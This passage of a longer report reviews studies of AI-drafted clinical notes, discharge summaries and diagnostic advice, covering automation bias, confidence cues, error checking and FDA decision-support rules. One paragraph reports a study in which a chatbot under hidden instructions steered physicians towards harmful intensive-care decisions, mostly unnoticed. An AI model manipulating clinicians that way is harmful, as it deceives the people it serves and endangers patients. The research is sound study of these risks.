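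The problem was what the AI summaries contained, not their wording. When a model rephrased copied notes but kept their content, the later summaries did not get measurably worse. Software could therefore use the label to exclude AI summaries and give the model the original notes instead. It can't do the same with a scribe's note, which may be the only account of the visit. The label also has to stay with the text when someone copies it, or the admission note in the example would look like a doctor's own work.

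Comparing sources could have stopped the hydralazine error on the first day. Ordinary software can check each drug in a new note against that day's prescriptions and flag any mismatch before the doctor signs. Many mismatches will be legitimate, such as a drug prescribed by another clinic, so the software would have to limit its alerts or doctors would start to ignore them.

Looking for errors within a single note is less reliable. *Importance of Prompt Optimisation for Error Detection in Medical Notes* (Myles, Schrempf and Harris-Birtill, 2026) tested models on short texts that contained either one medical error or none. GPT-5 classified 66.9 per cent correctly, and 78.5 per cent after software had improved its prompt. Two doctors in an earlier study of the same material scored 71.6 and 79.6 per cent.

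Smaller models can get respectable scores on error detection without being able to tell correct notes from faulty ones. Zhang and Beheshti (2026), in *Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection*, tested 15 of them on pairs of notes that differed only in one sentence, which was wrong in one note and corrected in the other. Random guessing would classify both notes correctly in about a quarter of pairs, and 13 of the 15 models did worse than that. They often identified the faulty sentence but also flagged the corrected version. A model that flags every note catches all the errors, and half of its flags are right. This gives it an F1 score, which combines those two rates, of 0.67, even though it classifies no pair correctly.

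The most direct remedy for false agreement is to trace each fact to its first entry. Citations, including those in Duke's Scout, show where the model read a fact, but that passage may be a copy. Software that stored the origin of pasted text could display "Hydralazine: two notes, one origin (AI-drafted visit note, 3 March). No matching prescription." None of these studies tested whether such a display would change what clinicians do. A fact can also be traced only as far back as the surviving evidence, so if the clinic has deleted the recording of the March visit, the doctor may have to ask the patient what she takes.

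## Automation bias: two trials in Pakistan of physicians given wrong AI advice

Labels, citations and comparisons between sources help only if the clinician is willing to doubt what the software shows. Two randomised trials in Pakistan measured automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking it oneself, by planting errors in a language model's diagnostic advice. In the first, the errors lowered physicians' scores even though every participant had taken a 20-hour course on AI. The second tested a warning light, which helped somewhat.

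### Three altered suggestions out of six

Ihsan Qazi of the Lahore University of Management Sciences led the first trial, which ran from 20 June to 15 August 2025. Its results appear in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. The 44 physicians had taken a course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the answers. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, using ordinary medical references and, if they wished, suggestions from GPT-4o. About 70 per cent of participants in each of the trial's two groups consulted the model, according to NEJM Clinician, a research digest for doctors.

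Half of the physicians received unaltered suggestions for all six cases. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into three of the six. The trial's registration, *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning* (Lahore University of Management Sciences), describes the errors as subtle but clinically significant, and says trained doctors should be able to identify them.

*When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis first?* (Bihorac, 2026) gives an example from the trial's supplement. A 55-year-old woman had trouble swallowing, drooping eyelids and weakness that got worse during the day. Her blood contained antibodies associated with myasthenia gravis, a treatable disease that disrupts signals from nerves to muscles. The altered suggestion was amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), which is fatal. It cited an electromyogram (a test of the muscles'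 electrical activity) that did not appear in the case, so a physician could have caught the error by rereading the page.

| Average per case | Unaltered advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic accuracy (overall reasoning score) | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points (8.3 to 19.7) |
| Top-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6) |

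The adjusted differences come from the trial's statistical model, so they do not equal the unadjusted gaps of 11.6 and 14.4 points. If every physician finished all six cases, each group made 132 top-choice diagnoses, and the group given advice with planted errors got about 19 fewer right.

Three physicians graded the answers without knowing which group each came from. The overall score included points for plausible diagnoses, evidence for and against them, and sensible next steps, but the single most likely diagnosis counted for much more, up to 18 points according to the registration. If each of the three diagnoses allowed one point for supporting evidence and one for opposing evidence, the maximum was 30, so the top choice made up 60 per cent of the score. About 11 of the 14 lost points (0.6 × 18.3) would then have come from the top choice.

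An earlier registration, Lahore University of Management Sciences' *Trust or Verify?* (2025), gave the top choice only two points out of about 23. With those weights, the same answers would have lost perhaps 8 or 9 points overall. The planted errors would still have done harm, but the figure of 14 depends partly on how the researchers scored the cases. The top-choice result does not depend on the weights.

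### What an average over six cases hides

The trial's abstract reports averages over all six cases, not separate results for the altered ones. Since each physician had three cases of each kind,

average loss = (3 × loss on altered cases + 3 × loss on unaltered cases) / 6

If both groups did equally well on the unaltered cases, the whole loss fell on the three altered ones, where it was twice the average, or 28 points on the overall score and about 37 on the top choice. The loss was probably larger among physicians who read the wrong suggestions, because the errors could not mislead anyone who never consulted the model. Dividing by 0.7 to adjust for this gives about 52 points on the top choice. On that estimate, physicians who read a wrong suggestion chose the right diagnosis roughly 40 per cent of the time, instead of 90 per cent.

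These figures could be too high or too low. A physician who caught the ALS error might have stopped trusting the model and rejected good advice on the next case, which would shift some of the loss to the unaltered cases. Catching the error might instead have made the physician more careful, which would raise scores on the unaltered cases and mean that the loss on the altered ones was even greater.

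Scores varied more in the group with planted errors (standard deviation 30.5 points) than in the other group (19.7), which suggests that the loss was concentrated in some cases. A large loss on half the cases would widen the spread, especially if some physicians followed the bad advice and others rejected it, while a similar small loss on every case would not have widened it much.

A mammogram study by Dratsch and colleagues, described in the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, did report the wrong-advice cases separately. The researchers showed 27 radiologists ratings that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten were all correct, to build trust, and then 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong rather than right, accuracy fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent among inexperienced readers and from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent among very experienced readers. Averaged over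 all 40 cases, the 60-point drop among inexperienced readers would look like a drop of 18 points.

Errors should be much rarer in routine use than in either experiment, so a hospital that monitored only average accuracy would probably not notice them. The average scores in the Scout trial could likewise hide a rare, serious error.

### Experience and training

The first trial compared flawed advice with good advice and had no group without AI, so it cannot show whether physicians would have done better without the model. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, another trial in Pakistan, included such a group. Among the 58 trained physicians who completed it, those with access to a model scored 71.4 per cent, and those with only conventional references scored 42.6 per cent. The model alone scored 11.5 points higher than the physicians who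 used it, so some of them probably lost points by rejecting good advice. Teaching physicians to distrust everything a model suggests would therefore also cause errors.

Wrong advice may also mislead people whether it comes from an AI or a person. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) cites an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which people wrote all the advice but the researchers labelled some of it as AI. Inaccurate advice made participants significantly less accurate under either label. Some of the effect in Pakistan may likewise be ordinary deference to a confident second opinion. If so, an "AI-generated" label would do little to make readers more careful, though it would still help them trace where an error came from.

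All participants in both Lahore trials had AI training, so neither trial measures how much the training helped. The first shows only that a 20-hour course did not prevent a large drop in performance. To measure the benefit, researchers would have to randomise physicians to take the course or not, then give both groups the same flawed advice.

How people practise with AI may also matter. Bihorac describes a preprint on fourth-year medical students in China, some of whom used an AI that asked them to explain their reasoning and gave no answers. A week after the researchers withdrew the tools, 24.6 per cent of the students who had started with this version solved a difficult case, compared with 14.4 per cent of those who could ask an AI for answers from the start. Students who had worked without AI did worst, at 9 per cent. The test used only one case and measured unaided diagnosis, not the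 ability to spot a model's errors.

Clinical experience gave no clear protection in a harsher test, reported by Barrit, Salvagno and colleagues in *Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence* (2026). They had 225 physicians from 42 countries use a chatbot to help make decisions about neurological intensive care, their own field. Each physician used the same model under two sets of hidden instructions. Physicians chose a harmful option in 49 per cent of the targeted decisions when the model was instructed to steer them towards one, compared with 2 per cent when it was instructed to steer them towards correct options. Of the 190 physicians who made at least one harmful decision with the harmful version, 141 reported nothing unusual about it. The rate should be lower for ordinary mistakes, such as an accidental error in a chart summary, because a chatbot instructed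 to mislead can adapt its arguments to a physician's objections.

### A traffic light from three other ratings

In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a preprint posted in June 2026, Qazi, Ali and colleagues tested whether a warning could help physicians decide which suggestions to doubt. The 72 physicians, all with AI training, diagnosed six written cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT-5.1. This time, the suggestions contained errors in three of the six cases for both groups. One group saw only the suggestions, while the other also saw a coloured light for each suggestion and ChatGPT's general accuracy on standard medical tests, as a reminder that it makes mistakes.

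The registration, Lahore University of Management Sciences' *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, explains how the light works. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 each rate their confidence in the suggestion, and the software averages the three ratings. The light is red if the average is below ChatGPT's general accuracy, orange if it is above that but below 100 per cent, and green only if all three models are completely confident. In these invented examples, the general accuracy is 85 per cent:

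| Three confidence ratings (%) | Average (%) | Light |
|---|---|---|
| 95, 80, 50 | 75 | Red |
| 100, 100, 60 | 87 | Orange |
| 98, 98, 98 | 98 | Orange |
| 100, 100, 100 | 100 | Green |

The second and third rows get the same colour, although one model gave a low rating in the second. With two ratings of 100, the third could fall to 55 before the light turned red. If only one model detected that the electromyogram did not exist, high ratings from the other two could still keep the light from turning red. Displaying the lowest rating, or a warning that the ratings differ, would preserve that information but cause more false alarms.

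Physicians with the cues scored 7.6 points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), so the benefit could be very small or quite large. If it came entirely from the three altered cases, the gain on those was about 15 points, but a reassuring light may also have helped physicians accept good advice on the others. Physicians received both cues together, so the trial cannot show whether the light or the accuracy figure improved their scores.

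The second trial used a newer model and different physicians, and it had no group that received only correct advice, so subtracting 7.6 from the first trial's 14.0 does not show that the cues recover half the loss.

The light fails when the rating models share an error. Suppose each model overlooks one wrong suggestion in five. If their mistakes were independent, all three would overlook the same suggestion only 0.8 per cent of the time (0.2³). If they shared the same errors because of similar training data, this could happen up to 20 per cent of the time, and the light would then be orange or green. GPT-5.1 was also rating advice from ChatGPT-5.1, so it would probably be confident in its own mistakes. The trial's errors were planted, which may have made them easier for the raters to detect than the model's own.

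A second difficulty, as with LLM judges, is that errors are rare in routine use. Most red lights could therefore be false alarms, and physicians might learn to ignore them. The trial could not show this because half of its suggestions were wrong.

Software could instead withhold uncertain advice. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested this approach with clinicians. When the AI was wrong, they diagnosed 63 per cent of cases correctly on their own but only 53 per cent with its advice, and their false positive rate rose from 28 to 44 per cent. Withholding uncertain advice reduced the damage overall, but clinicians then missed more diagnoses. A record assistant that did not mention a doubtful entry could also lead to missed diagnoses, because the reader might assume there was nothing to find.

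Showing the evidence behind a prediction is not a reliable remedy either. Bihorac cites a 2023 experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI predictions lowered the accuracy of 457 American clinicians by 11.3 percentage points. Highlighting the parts of the chest X-ray that the model had used did little to restore their accuracy.

### Whether the physician should answer first

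Another possible defence is for physicians to commit to a diagnosis before they see the model's. Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, compared this order with the reverse among 70 American physicians, nearly all specialists in internal medicine, using a customised version of GPT-4. Once both the physician and the model had given an opinion, the model could set out where they agreed and disagreed, criticise each diagnosis and discuss the case. The researchers planted no errors in the model's advice.

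| Who answered | Average score |
|---|---|
| Physician with conventional references | 75% |
| Physician first, then AI, then final answer | 82% |
| AI first, then physician | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

The 75 per cent comes from the first answers of the physicians who later saw the AI's opinion, not from a separate group. Some of their 7-point improvement could therefore be due to looking at the case a second time.

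The 3-point difference between the two orders could be chance (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6). On the final diagnosis and next steps, the decisions that most directly affect a patient, the group that saw the AI's opinion first scored 8.9 points higher. This does not mean that seeing it first is safer, because the model was usually right, and giving it more influence should therefore raise the average score. Greater influence would also do more harm when the model is wrong, and a trial without planted errors is poorly suited to measuring that harm.

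Even here, the AI sometimes made physicians' answers worse. Among those who answered before seeing its opinion, the score for diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after they saw it, stayed the same in 83 and fell in 12.

A physician who answers first can also bias the model's second opinion. The model's list included all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48 per cent of the 29 cases where it had seen the physician's list, but in only 3 per cent of 29 matched cases where it went first. The physician's answer sometimes influenced the model even when it was told to disregard that answer. When the model has seen the physician's answer, its agreement is therefore weak evidence that the answer is right. A doctor who types "She isn't on a blood thinner, is she?" might likewise get a less careful search than one who asks which anticoagulants she has taken, though Everett and colleagues did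 not test questions about charts.

Other studies disagree about how much the order matters. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that physicians deferred more to an AI when they saw its recommendation before forming their own judgement. But in an experiment Bihorac describes, 48 physicians listened to recorded heart sounds while an AI became less and less reliable. Recording their own judgement first did not improve their overall accuracy. Bihorac suggests that hospitals buying a diagnostic tool ask for a demonstration in which the physician and the AI each record an impression before either sees the other's. This would keep the two opinions independent, but someone would still have to decide which was right when they differed.

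### A live trial that found no change in the notes

A much larger trial, reported in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), found no sign that physicians were copying the AI's conclusions. It randomised 2,069 patients at two hospitals in western China. Two-thirds talked to a chatbot for about three and a half minutes before seeing a specialist, and the chatbot wrote a referral report with the patient's history, possible diagnoses and suggested tests. Consultations were 28.7 per cent shorter when patients had used the chatbot on their own.

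The researchers looked for automation bias in the specialists' subsequent notes. They tried using software to identify which notes were for patients who had used the chatbot, but it did little better than chance (an F1 score of 0.57, P = 0.81). The history, examination, diagnosis, tests and treatment also showed no significant differences when compared separately. Tao and colleagues call this "compelling evidence against the direct adoption" of the chatbot's content.

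That conclusion is too strong. The trial report describes no planted errors, and if the chatbot was usually right, specialists who copied its diagnosis would write much the same notes as those who reached it independently. Where the notes had an entry to compare, they agreed with the chatbot's report more than nine times in ten, which fits either explanation. The test also looked for systematic differences between groups of notes, so it could easily miss a few patients whose specialists had accepted a wrong suggestion.

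The trial does provide evidence about ordinary working conditions, which the Pakistani trials could not. The 111 specialists spent an average of 15 seconds on each chatbot report, which left little time to check anything, whereas the physicians in the first Lahore trial had about 12 minutes per case. But the specialists then met the patient and could ask about the history themselves, so they did not have to rely on the chatbot alone for facts.

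### When the software has already filtered the facts

In the written cases from Lahore, the physicians had all the relevant facts on the page and the model supplied only an opinion about them, whereas a record assistant supplies the facts themselves. If a doctor asked for a summary of the record of the woman with myasthenia gravis, it might mention her weakness and trouble swallowing but leave out the antibodies, the drooping eyelids and the way her weakness changes during the day. The doctor could then reasonably suspect ALS, because nothing in the summary would conflict with that diagnosis.

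The remedies would also work poorly when the doctor relies on an incomplete summary. A doctor who writes down a diagnosis before asking for the AI's opinion would still start from that summary. If the three rating models also read only the summary, they would have no basis for turning the light red. They would need to search the chart independently, which would make the light slower and more expensive.

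For these reasons, the Lahore trials may underestimate the danger of omissions. On the other hand, a doctor on a ward can examine the patient, ask about her symptoms or open the chart, and may already know her from earlier visits. Participants in a written test can't do any of this, and they know that no real patient will suffer if they are wrong. The loss of 14 points therefore can't serve as an estimate for record assistants, whose effect could be larger or smaller.

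No published trial appears to have directly tested how omissions from a record assistant's answer affect treatment decisions. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that most randomised studies of diagnostic support have used fixed written cases or structured tasks. The Duke trial of Scout did use real charts, but participants extracted information rather than deciding on treatment, and nobody planted errors. In the CARE study, clinicians knew they were looking for omissions and had the source in front of them.

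*Doctors vs. Algorithms* comes closer in one respect, because its physicians had no medical history to consult. They received an AI's classifications of patients, saw how the patients fared with or without a treatment, and struggled to learn from outcomes that contradicted the AI. But they could still see the contradictory evidence, which clinicians can't do when a model omits it.

Epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025) summarises a simulation in which 20 primary care physicians reviewed 18 patient messages, four of which had AI-written replies with a planted factual error or potentially harmful omission. For each faulty draft, 13 to 15 of the 20 physicians failed to correct the problem adequately. The physicians sent 35 to 45 per cent of the faulty drafts unedited, and 75 per cent of the physicians considered the drafts safe. The simulation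 appears to be the source of the detection rate of a quarter to a third that Fox and colleagues cite. It tested whether physicians corrected replies and did not measure whether an incomplete account of the chart changed their treatment decisions.

In the UCLA trial of Epic's summariser, real clinicians receive facts that the software has filtered, but the main outcome is how demanding they find their preparation. The trial registration that Syfrah reproduces says the software does not store the summaries in the patient's chart. Unless UCLA keeps copies elsewhere, nobody will be able to check later whether a clinician who missed a blood thinner had read a summary that omitted it.

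Researchers could test this directly by leaving facts out of an assistant's answers about complete charts. One group of physicians might receive an answer that includes a patient's apixaban, and another the same answer without it. Both groups could open the chart, and the researchers would record who opened it and who went ahead with the lumbar puncture. A third group would work from the chart alone, because physicians who search by hand will sometimes miss the apixaban too.

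## Discharge summaries drafted by AI: what the signing clinician catches

When a patient leaves hospital, a doctor writes a discharge summary for whoever takes over the patient's care. A language model can now use the notes from the stay to draft the summary's narrative section, the hospital course, for the doctor to edit and sign. The next clinician can't tell from the signed version which sentences the doctor checked.

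*Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (2025) measured how many errors there are to catch. For 100 hospital stays at the University of California, San Francisco, 22 attending (senior) physicians reviewed a model's unedited draft and the physician's original summary without knowing which was which.

| Average per summary | Model | Physician |
|---|---|---|
| Overall quality (1 to 5) | 3.67 | 3.77 |
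| Comprehensiveness (1 to 5) | 3.72 | 4.13 |
| Concision (1 to 5) | 4.01 | 3.70 |
| Inaccuracies, omissions and hallucinations | 2.91 | 1.82 |
| Potential harm of the whole summary (0 to 7) | 0.84 | 0.36 |

The difference in overall quality could be due to chance. The model made clearly more errors than the physicians, about 110 more across the 100 summaries, but only one more that could cause permanent harm or worse (six versus five).

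An editor would have to remove about 37 per cent of the errors in the model's drafts ((2.91 − 1.82) / 2.91), without adding any, to match the physicians' error rate. In the test Fox and colleagues cite, physicians who did not see the source caught slightly less than that, between a quarter and a third of planted omissions.

### What residents changed at NYU Langone

*Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model* (Small, Austrian and colleagues, 2025) included the editing step in a study at NYU Langone Health in New York. The study used Epic's drafting tool on 100 general medicine admissions from December 2023, each lasting four to eight days. The models of the time couldn't process the notes from a whole stay at once, so GPT-3.5 summarised each note and GPT-4 combined the results into daily summaries, then into accounts of what had changed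 from day to day. The final draft summarised these summaries and often put events in the wrong order.

Ten residents, who are doctors in specialist training, edited both the AI draft and the hospital course that clinicians had originally written. They read each chart for ten minutes, then had three minutes to improve each version. Nobody told them which was which. The researchers measured editing with the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of characters one must insert, delete or replace to turn one text into another:

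share edited = Levenshtein distance / length of the longer version

The residents edited 31.5 per cent of the text in the AI drafts and 44.8 per cent in the physicians' versions, partly because the AI drafts were about a quarter longer. They made 21 per cent fewer character changes to the AI drafts, but this difference could be due to chance.

Eight attending physicians then compared the edited versions. Two of them rated each pair, judging which version was freer of confabulations, the study's word for hallucinated or wrong statements. They saw no difference in 129 of the 200 comparisons, favoured the physician's version in 52, usually slightly, and favoured the AI version in 19. Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’* reports that the AI summaries contained more errors. That fits these ratings, but the physicians did not count errors, and the study gives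 no number for either version.

Attendings in the NYU study rated the edited AI versions as more complete, whereas UCSF's reviewers found the model's drafts less comprehensive. The studies used different prompts, and NYU's defined completeness in terms of the patient's presentation, treatment and condition at discharge. A draft can cover all three and still omit an important detail.

### A better draft or weaker checking

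Residents might edit an AI draft less because it needs less correction, or because its fluent prose makes them less suspicious. This invented example shows how both could produce the same amount of editing:

| | Errors before editing | Errors removed | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physician's text | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| AI draft, if it is better | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| AI draft, if checking is weaker | 4 | 1 | 3 |

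The amount of editing is also a poor guide to which errors an editor caught. Changing "5 mg" to "50 mg" adds one character, or 0.05 per cent of a 2,000-character summary, while deleting a correct but unnecessary 100-character sentence counts as 5 per cent.

Small and colleagues call their result the first evidence that AI drafts may lead hurried clinicians to make more documentation errors than they do now. They list automation bias as one possible cause, but their result could occur without it. If the drafts started with as many errors as UCSF's, and the residents checked both versions equally carefully and removed half the errors from each, the AI summaries would still have about 1.5 errors and the physicians' 0.9. The residents also didn't know which text was written by AI, although some may have guessed.

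To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to have reviewers with plenty of time count the errors in each version before and after editing. They could also plant the same errors in AI and physician texts and compare how many the residents removed from each. NYU's attendings saw only the edited versions, so nobody knows which errors the residents caught.

The time limits may have made errors even harder to catch. Subramanian and Rosner (2025), in *Advancing Toward Clinical Deployment of AI-Generated Discharge Summaries*, point out that ten minutes with an unfamiliar patient's chart may not be enough to detect subtle errors. A doctor who has cared for the patient all week would have an advantage.

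The tool has also changed. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* describes Epic's version at a Dutch hospital in 2025, which ran on GPT-4o with a context window of 128,000 tokens. Small and colleagues say that longer windows remove the need to summarize summaries, so newer versions should make fewer mistakes about the order of events.

### Stanford's pilot with real patients

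Stanford University's *AI eases burden of hospital discharge summaries* (2026) describes a pilot with Stanford physicians, whose results appeared in *JAMA Network Open* in May 2026. From 1 August to 11 October 2025, a tool called MedAgentBrief emailed the 11 physicians on a 24-bed unit a new draft discharge summary for each of their patients every morning. The physicians could use, edit or ignore the drafts, and they used the AI text in 219 of 384 discharges (57 per cent).

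The physicians gave feedback on 100 unedited drafts. They reported omissions in 25, inaccuracies in 20 and hallucinations in two. They rated 88 as having no potential for harm, 11 as having potential for mild harm and one as likely to cause moderate harm. (Stanford University's article gives 21 for mild harm, but the ratings would then add up to more than 100.)

The doctors who received the drafts gave these ratings, and they had used 88 of the 100 drafts they rated. Only 12 of the 165 unused drafts received feedback. If doctors ignored some drafts because they were poor, the ratings make the tool look better than it was.

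In the draft rated as likely to cause moderate harm, the model wrote that the patient had switched from intravenous to oral antibiotics. It left out that the nine-day treatment was already complete and that the oral drug was given to prevent infection because of an unrelated condition. A family doctor reading this could think the original infection still needed treatment, and stop the preventive drug once that infection seemed to have cleared. Independent reviewers, however, judged that the draft posed no risk.

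TechTarget's *Agentic AI discharge summaries linked to safety, clinician wellbeing* quotes the study's statement that the omissions "were identifiable during physician review". This is true of every omission counted, because the count included only those that physicians identified and reported. No one in the pilot independently compared all 100 drafts, or the signed summaries, with the charts, so the results can't show what physicians missed.

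### Why the savings felt larger than they were

About two-thirds of the physicians felt that the tool saved time, and nearly a third put the saving at more than 15 minutes per summary, TechTarget reports. The record software's logs showed much smaller savings. Of the seven physicians with earlier data for comparison, five spent less time per summary and two spent more. The often-quoted 2.9 minutes, which TechTarget describes as the average, is the largest reduction, from a median of 10.7 minutes to 7.8, and could be due to chance. Even if the tool had saved 2.9 minutes on each of the 219 summaries, the total would be about 10.6 hours, or roughly six minutes per physician per week.

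The researchers' explanation is that revising a draft feels like less effort than writing one. The logs may also have missed some of the time saved, because they measured time spent in the discharge summary, which may exclude time spent reading elsewhere in the chart. April Liang, a Stanford hospital physician who co-wrote the study, estimates that a summary takes her 15 to 30 minutes, well above the logged median. If physicians read less of the chart because they had a draft, they saved time that the logs didn't record, but they also had less chance to notice what the draft had left out.

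In a survey reported by Yeh and colleagues, users of Duke's Scout also described saving 5 to 15 minutes per patient, but the randomised trial of Scout found a typical saving of 3.6 minutes on its own set of tasks.

Burnout scores at Stanford fell from 1.75 to 1.20 on a scale from 0 to 4, where higher is worse. The drop may be a real benefit even without a large time saving. But only ten physicians completed the surveys, two of them had worse scores, and the pilot had no comparison group, so something other than the tool could explain the change.

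### Whether clinicians check

Official guidance on AI scribes treats the clinician's review as the main protection against errors, according to *Regulating the drafting fiction*. After its study, NYU Langone made that review easier by linking every fact in a draft to the note it came from. Stanford's drafts also had links, and the physicians reported no citation errors, according to epocrates' *AI hospital summaries used safely, cut physician burnout* (2026). Neither hospital appears to have published how often physicians opened the links or how many errors they caught by doing so.

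Clinicians' own accounts suggest that checking is common but incomplete. In *Trusted but Not Fully Verified*, Stoiacovici, Tănase and colleagues (2026) surveyed staff at a Romanian hospital, 56 of whom used AI for documentation at least weekly, mostly through ChatGPT. These users said they checked an average of 70 per cent of outputs line by line, and 64 per cent of the users reported finding at least one clinically relevant error. Those who trusted AI more tended to check less, though the link was modest (a rank correlation of −0.31). People may overstate how carefully they check, and they can read a draft line by line without comparing it with the chart.

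Software logs are better evidence, but the closest available data come from summaries written mainly by a physician. In *Physicians' use of a digital tool with information views*, Emén, Torsvik and colleagues (2026) recorded 29 physicians reviewing three complex patients, whose notes ran from 997 to 3,050 pages. On average, a review took 24 minutes, and the physician opened 2.9 source links and 8.3 notes. The logs don't show whether the physicians were checking a statement or looking for more detail, and physicians might treat an AI summary differently.

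In *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models*, Verma, Alsentzer and colleagues (2025) asked eight physicians to answer 19 questions about each of eight patients with heart failure and to state when they had gone back to the chart. For some patients the physicians had only the chart, and for others they also had a summary by GPT-4o, with references giving the type and date of each source note.

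| | Chart alone | Chart and summary |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per patient | 10.30 minutes | 9.45 minutes |
| Correct answers | 88.1% | 86.7% |

Neither difference was statistically significant, so access to a summary did not clearly speed up the work. Physicians who relied on the summary for more questions finished faster, with no measurable loss of accuracy. But they chose how much to rely on it, and simpler charts may have let them both use the summary more and finish sooner. Eight physicians may also be too few to detect a small loss of accuracy.

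When the physicians had a summary, they relied on it alone for 69.5 per cent of questions. The share was 82.7 per cent for questions about past heart procedures but only 27.6 per cent for those about reasons to avoid ACE inhibitors, a common type of heart drug. Answers about ACE inhibitors often depend on what is absent, where a summary is weakest, so it is encouraging that these physicians seem to have gone back to the chart.

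Review can remove many errors when it is done well. *For the record*, a review of AI scribes, cites a fall in clinically significant errors from 63.6 to 7.8 per cent when people reviewed notes produced by speech recognition. A doctor who was present knows what such a note should say, but a hospital course covers days of work by many people, so no one doctor can check all of it from memory.

### How many claims a doctor can afford to check

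The time an AI draft saves depends on how much of it the doctor checks:

time saved = time to write unaided − (time to read and edit the draft + claims checked × time per check)

Suppose a summary takes 15 minutes to write unaided, the low end of Liang's estimate. The draft contains 30 claims. The doctor needs five minutes to read and edit it, close to the 4.5-minute average that *For the record* gives for scribes' notes in simulations. Opening a link and reading the passage takes 20 seconds. The number of claims and the time per check are invented.

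| Claims checked | Time spent checking | Time saved |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 minutes | 10 minutes |
| 6 | 2 minutes | 8 minutes |
| 15 | 5 minutes | 5 minutes |
| 30 | 10 minutes | None |

Checking all 30 claims takes about as long as Verma's physicians needed to review a chart without a summary, which leaves no time saved. At the same speed, nine extra checks per summary would cancel the largest reduction Stanford measured. Correcting errors also takes time. In *Artificial Intelligence-Generated Electronic Medical Record Summarization in Breast Surgical Oncology*, clinicians had to correct errors in 40 per cent of cases, and the pilot did not clearly show that the tool reduced their mental effort.

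Better links to the source notes make each statement easier to check. *Sentence-Level Provenance for AI Medical Record Summarization in a Click-to-Inspect Interface* (Parambath, Pulpo and Hartman, 2026) evaluated a display that opens the source note at the matching sentence. The 46 participants found it easy to use and liked being able to check only the statements that mattered, but the study did not report how many errors they caught. The software matched sentences by similarity of meaning and labeled a match "verified" if its cosine score was at least 0.70. "Takes apixaban" and "no longer takes apixaban" could score highly despite saying opposite things, so the doctor still has to read the passage.

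Checking every claim defeats the purpose of having AI write the draft, so doctors have to choose which to check, and choosing at random works badly. If three of the 30 claims are wrong, a doctor who checks six at random has about a 50 per cent chance of finding none of the errors. It is better to start with claims that are fairly likely to be wrong and dangerous if they are, such as drug doses, the reason for stopping a medicine and the plan for follow-up. The doses that Scout added up wrongly are an example. If software compares doses with the prescriptions, the doctor has more time to check reasons and plans.

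Knowing what a tool tends to miss helps clinicians catch omissions, which links can't do. According to epocrates, many of the items missing from Stanford's drafts were events that happened after the overnight draft, laboratory and pathology results stored outside the notes, or details the model hadn't identified as important. A doctor can check the morning's events and the pathology results in a minute or two. A short list of possible omissions from a detector such as Lin and colleagues' OmitEHR might help with the third kind. Having clinicians list key facts first, as in *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief*, takes too much of their time to use for every patient but would suit regular audits of signed summaries.

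Liang found the drafts most helpful for complex patients with long stays whom she had met shortly before discharge. One draft drew attention to anaemia that the patient's family doctor needed to know about. But doctors have the least personal knowledge of these patients to check a draft against. A hospital that expects the same quick review for every discharge will therefore probably miss the most errors in its most complicated cases.

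## The FDA's 2026 guidance and other rules for decision support software

The clinician's review also matters legally. In the United States, software that advises clinicians can be exempt from regulation as a medical device if it lets them check the basis of its advice for themselves. Congress created this exemption in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, publishes guidance on how it interprets the law.

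The current guidance is FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). It replaced a 2022 version on 6 January 2026, and FDA reissued it on 29 January with a small correction. The guidance isn't binding, but vendors can use it to judge which products FDA intends to regulate.

### The four tests

Software falls outside the legal definition of a device only if it passes all four tests:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from laboratory instruments, monitors and similar equipment.
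2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, either about the patient or from sources such as clinical guidelines.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
4. Its purpose is to let that professional independently review the basis of the recommendations, and not to have the professional rely primarily on them.

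The first two tests depend on the type of data. A radiologist's written report and a single potassium result in the record are medical information, but a scan is an image, and FDA treats frequent readings as a pattern. Software that searches a patient's hourly oxygen and heart-rate readings for signs of deterioration is therefore a device, even if it takes the readings from the record. A record assistant could also count as a device when a doctor asks it whether a patient got worse overnight.

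Under the third test, software may inform a clinician's judgement but not replace or direct it. Drug interaction alerts and prioritised lists of treatments pass, but alarms for sepsis or stroke do not. Software that advises patients or their carers is a device, because the exemption covers only advice to professionals.

### Reviewing the basis of a recommendation

The fourth test matters most for language models, whose reasoning is hard to inspect. FDA recommends that vendors do four things to pass it:

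- state the software's purpose, its intended users and the patients it is for
- identify the data it needs, including how to obtain them and how good they must be
- describe in plain language how they developed and validated the algorithm, with the data they used and the results of any clinical studies
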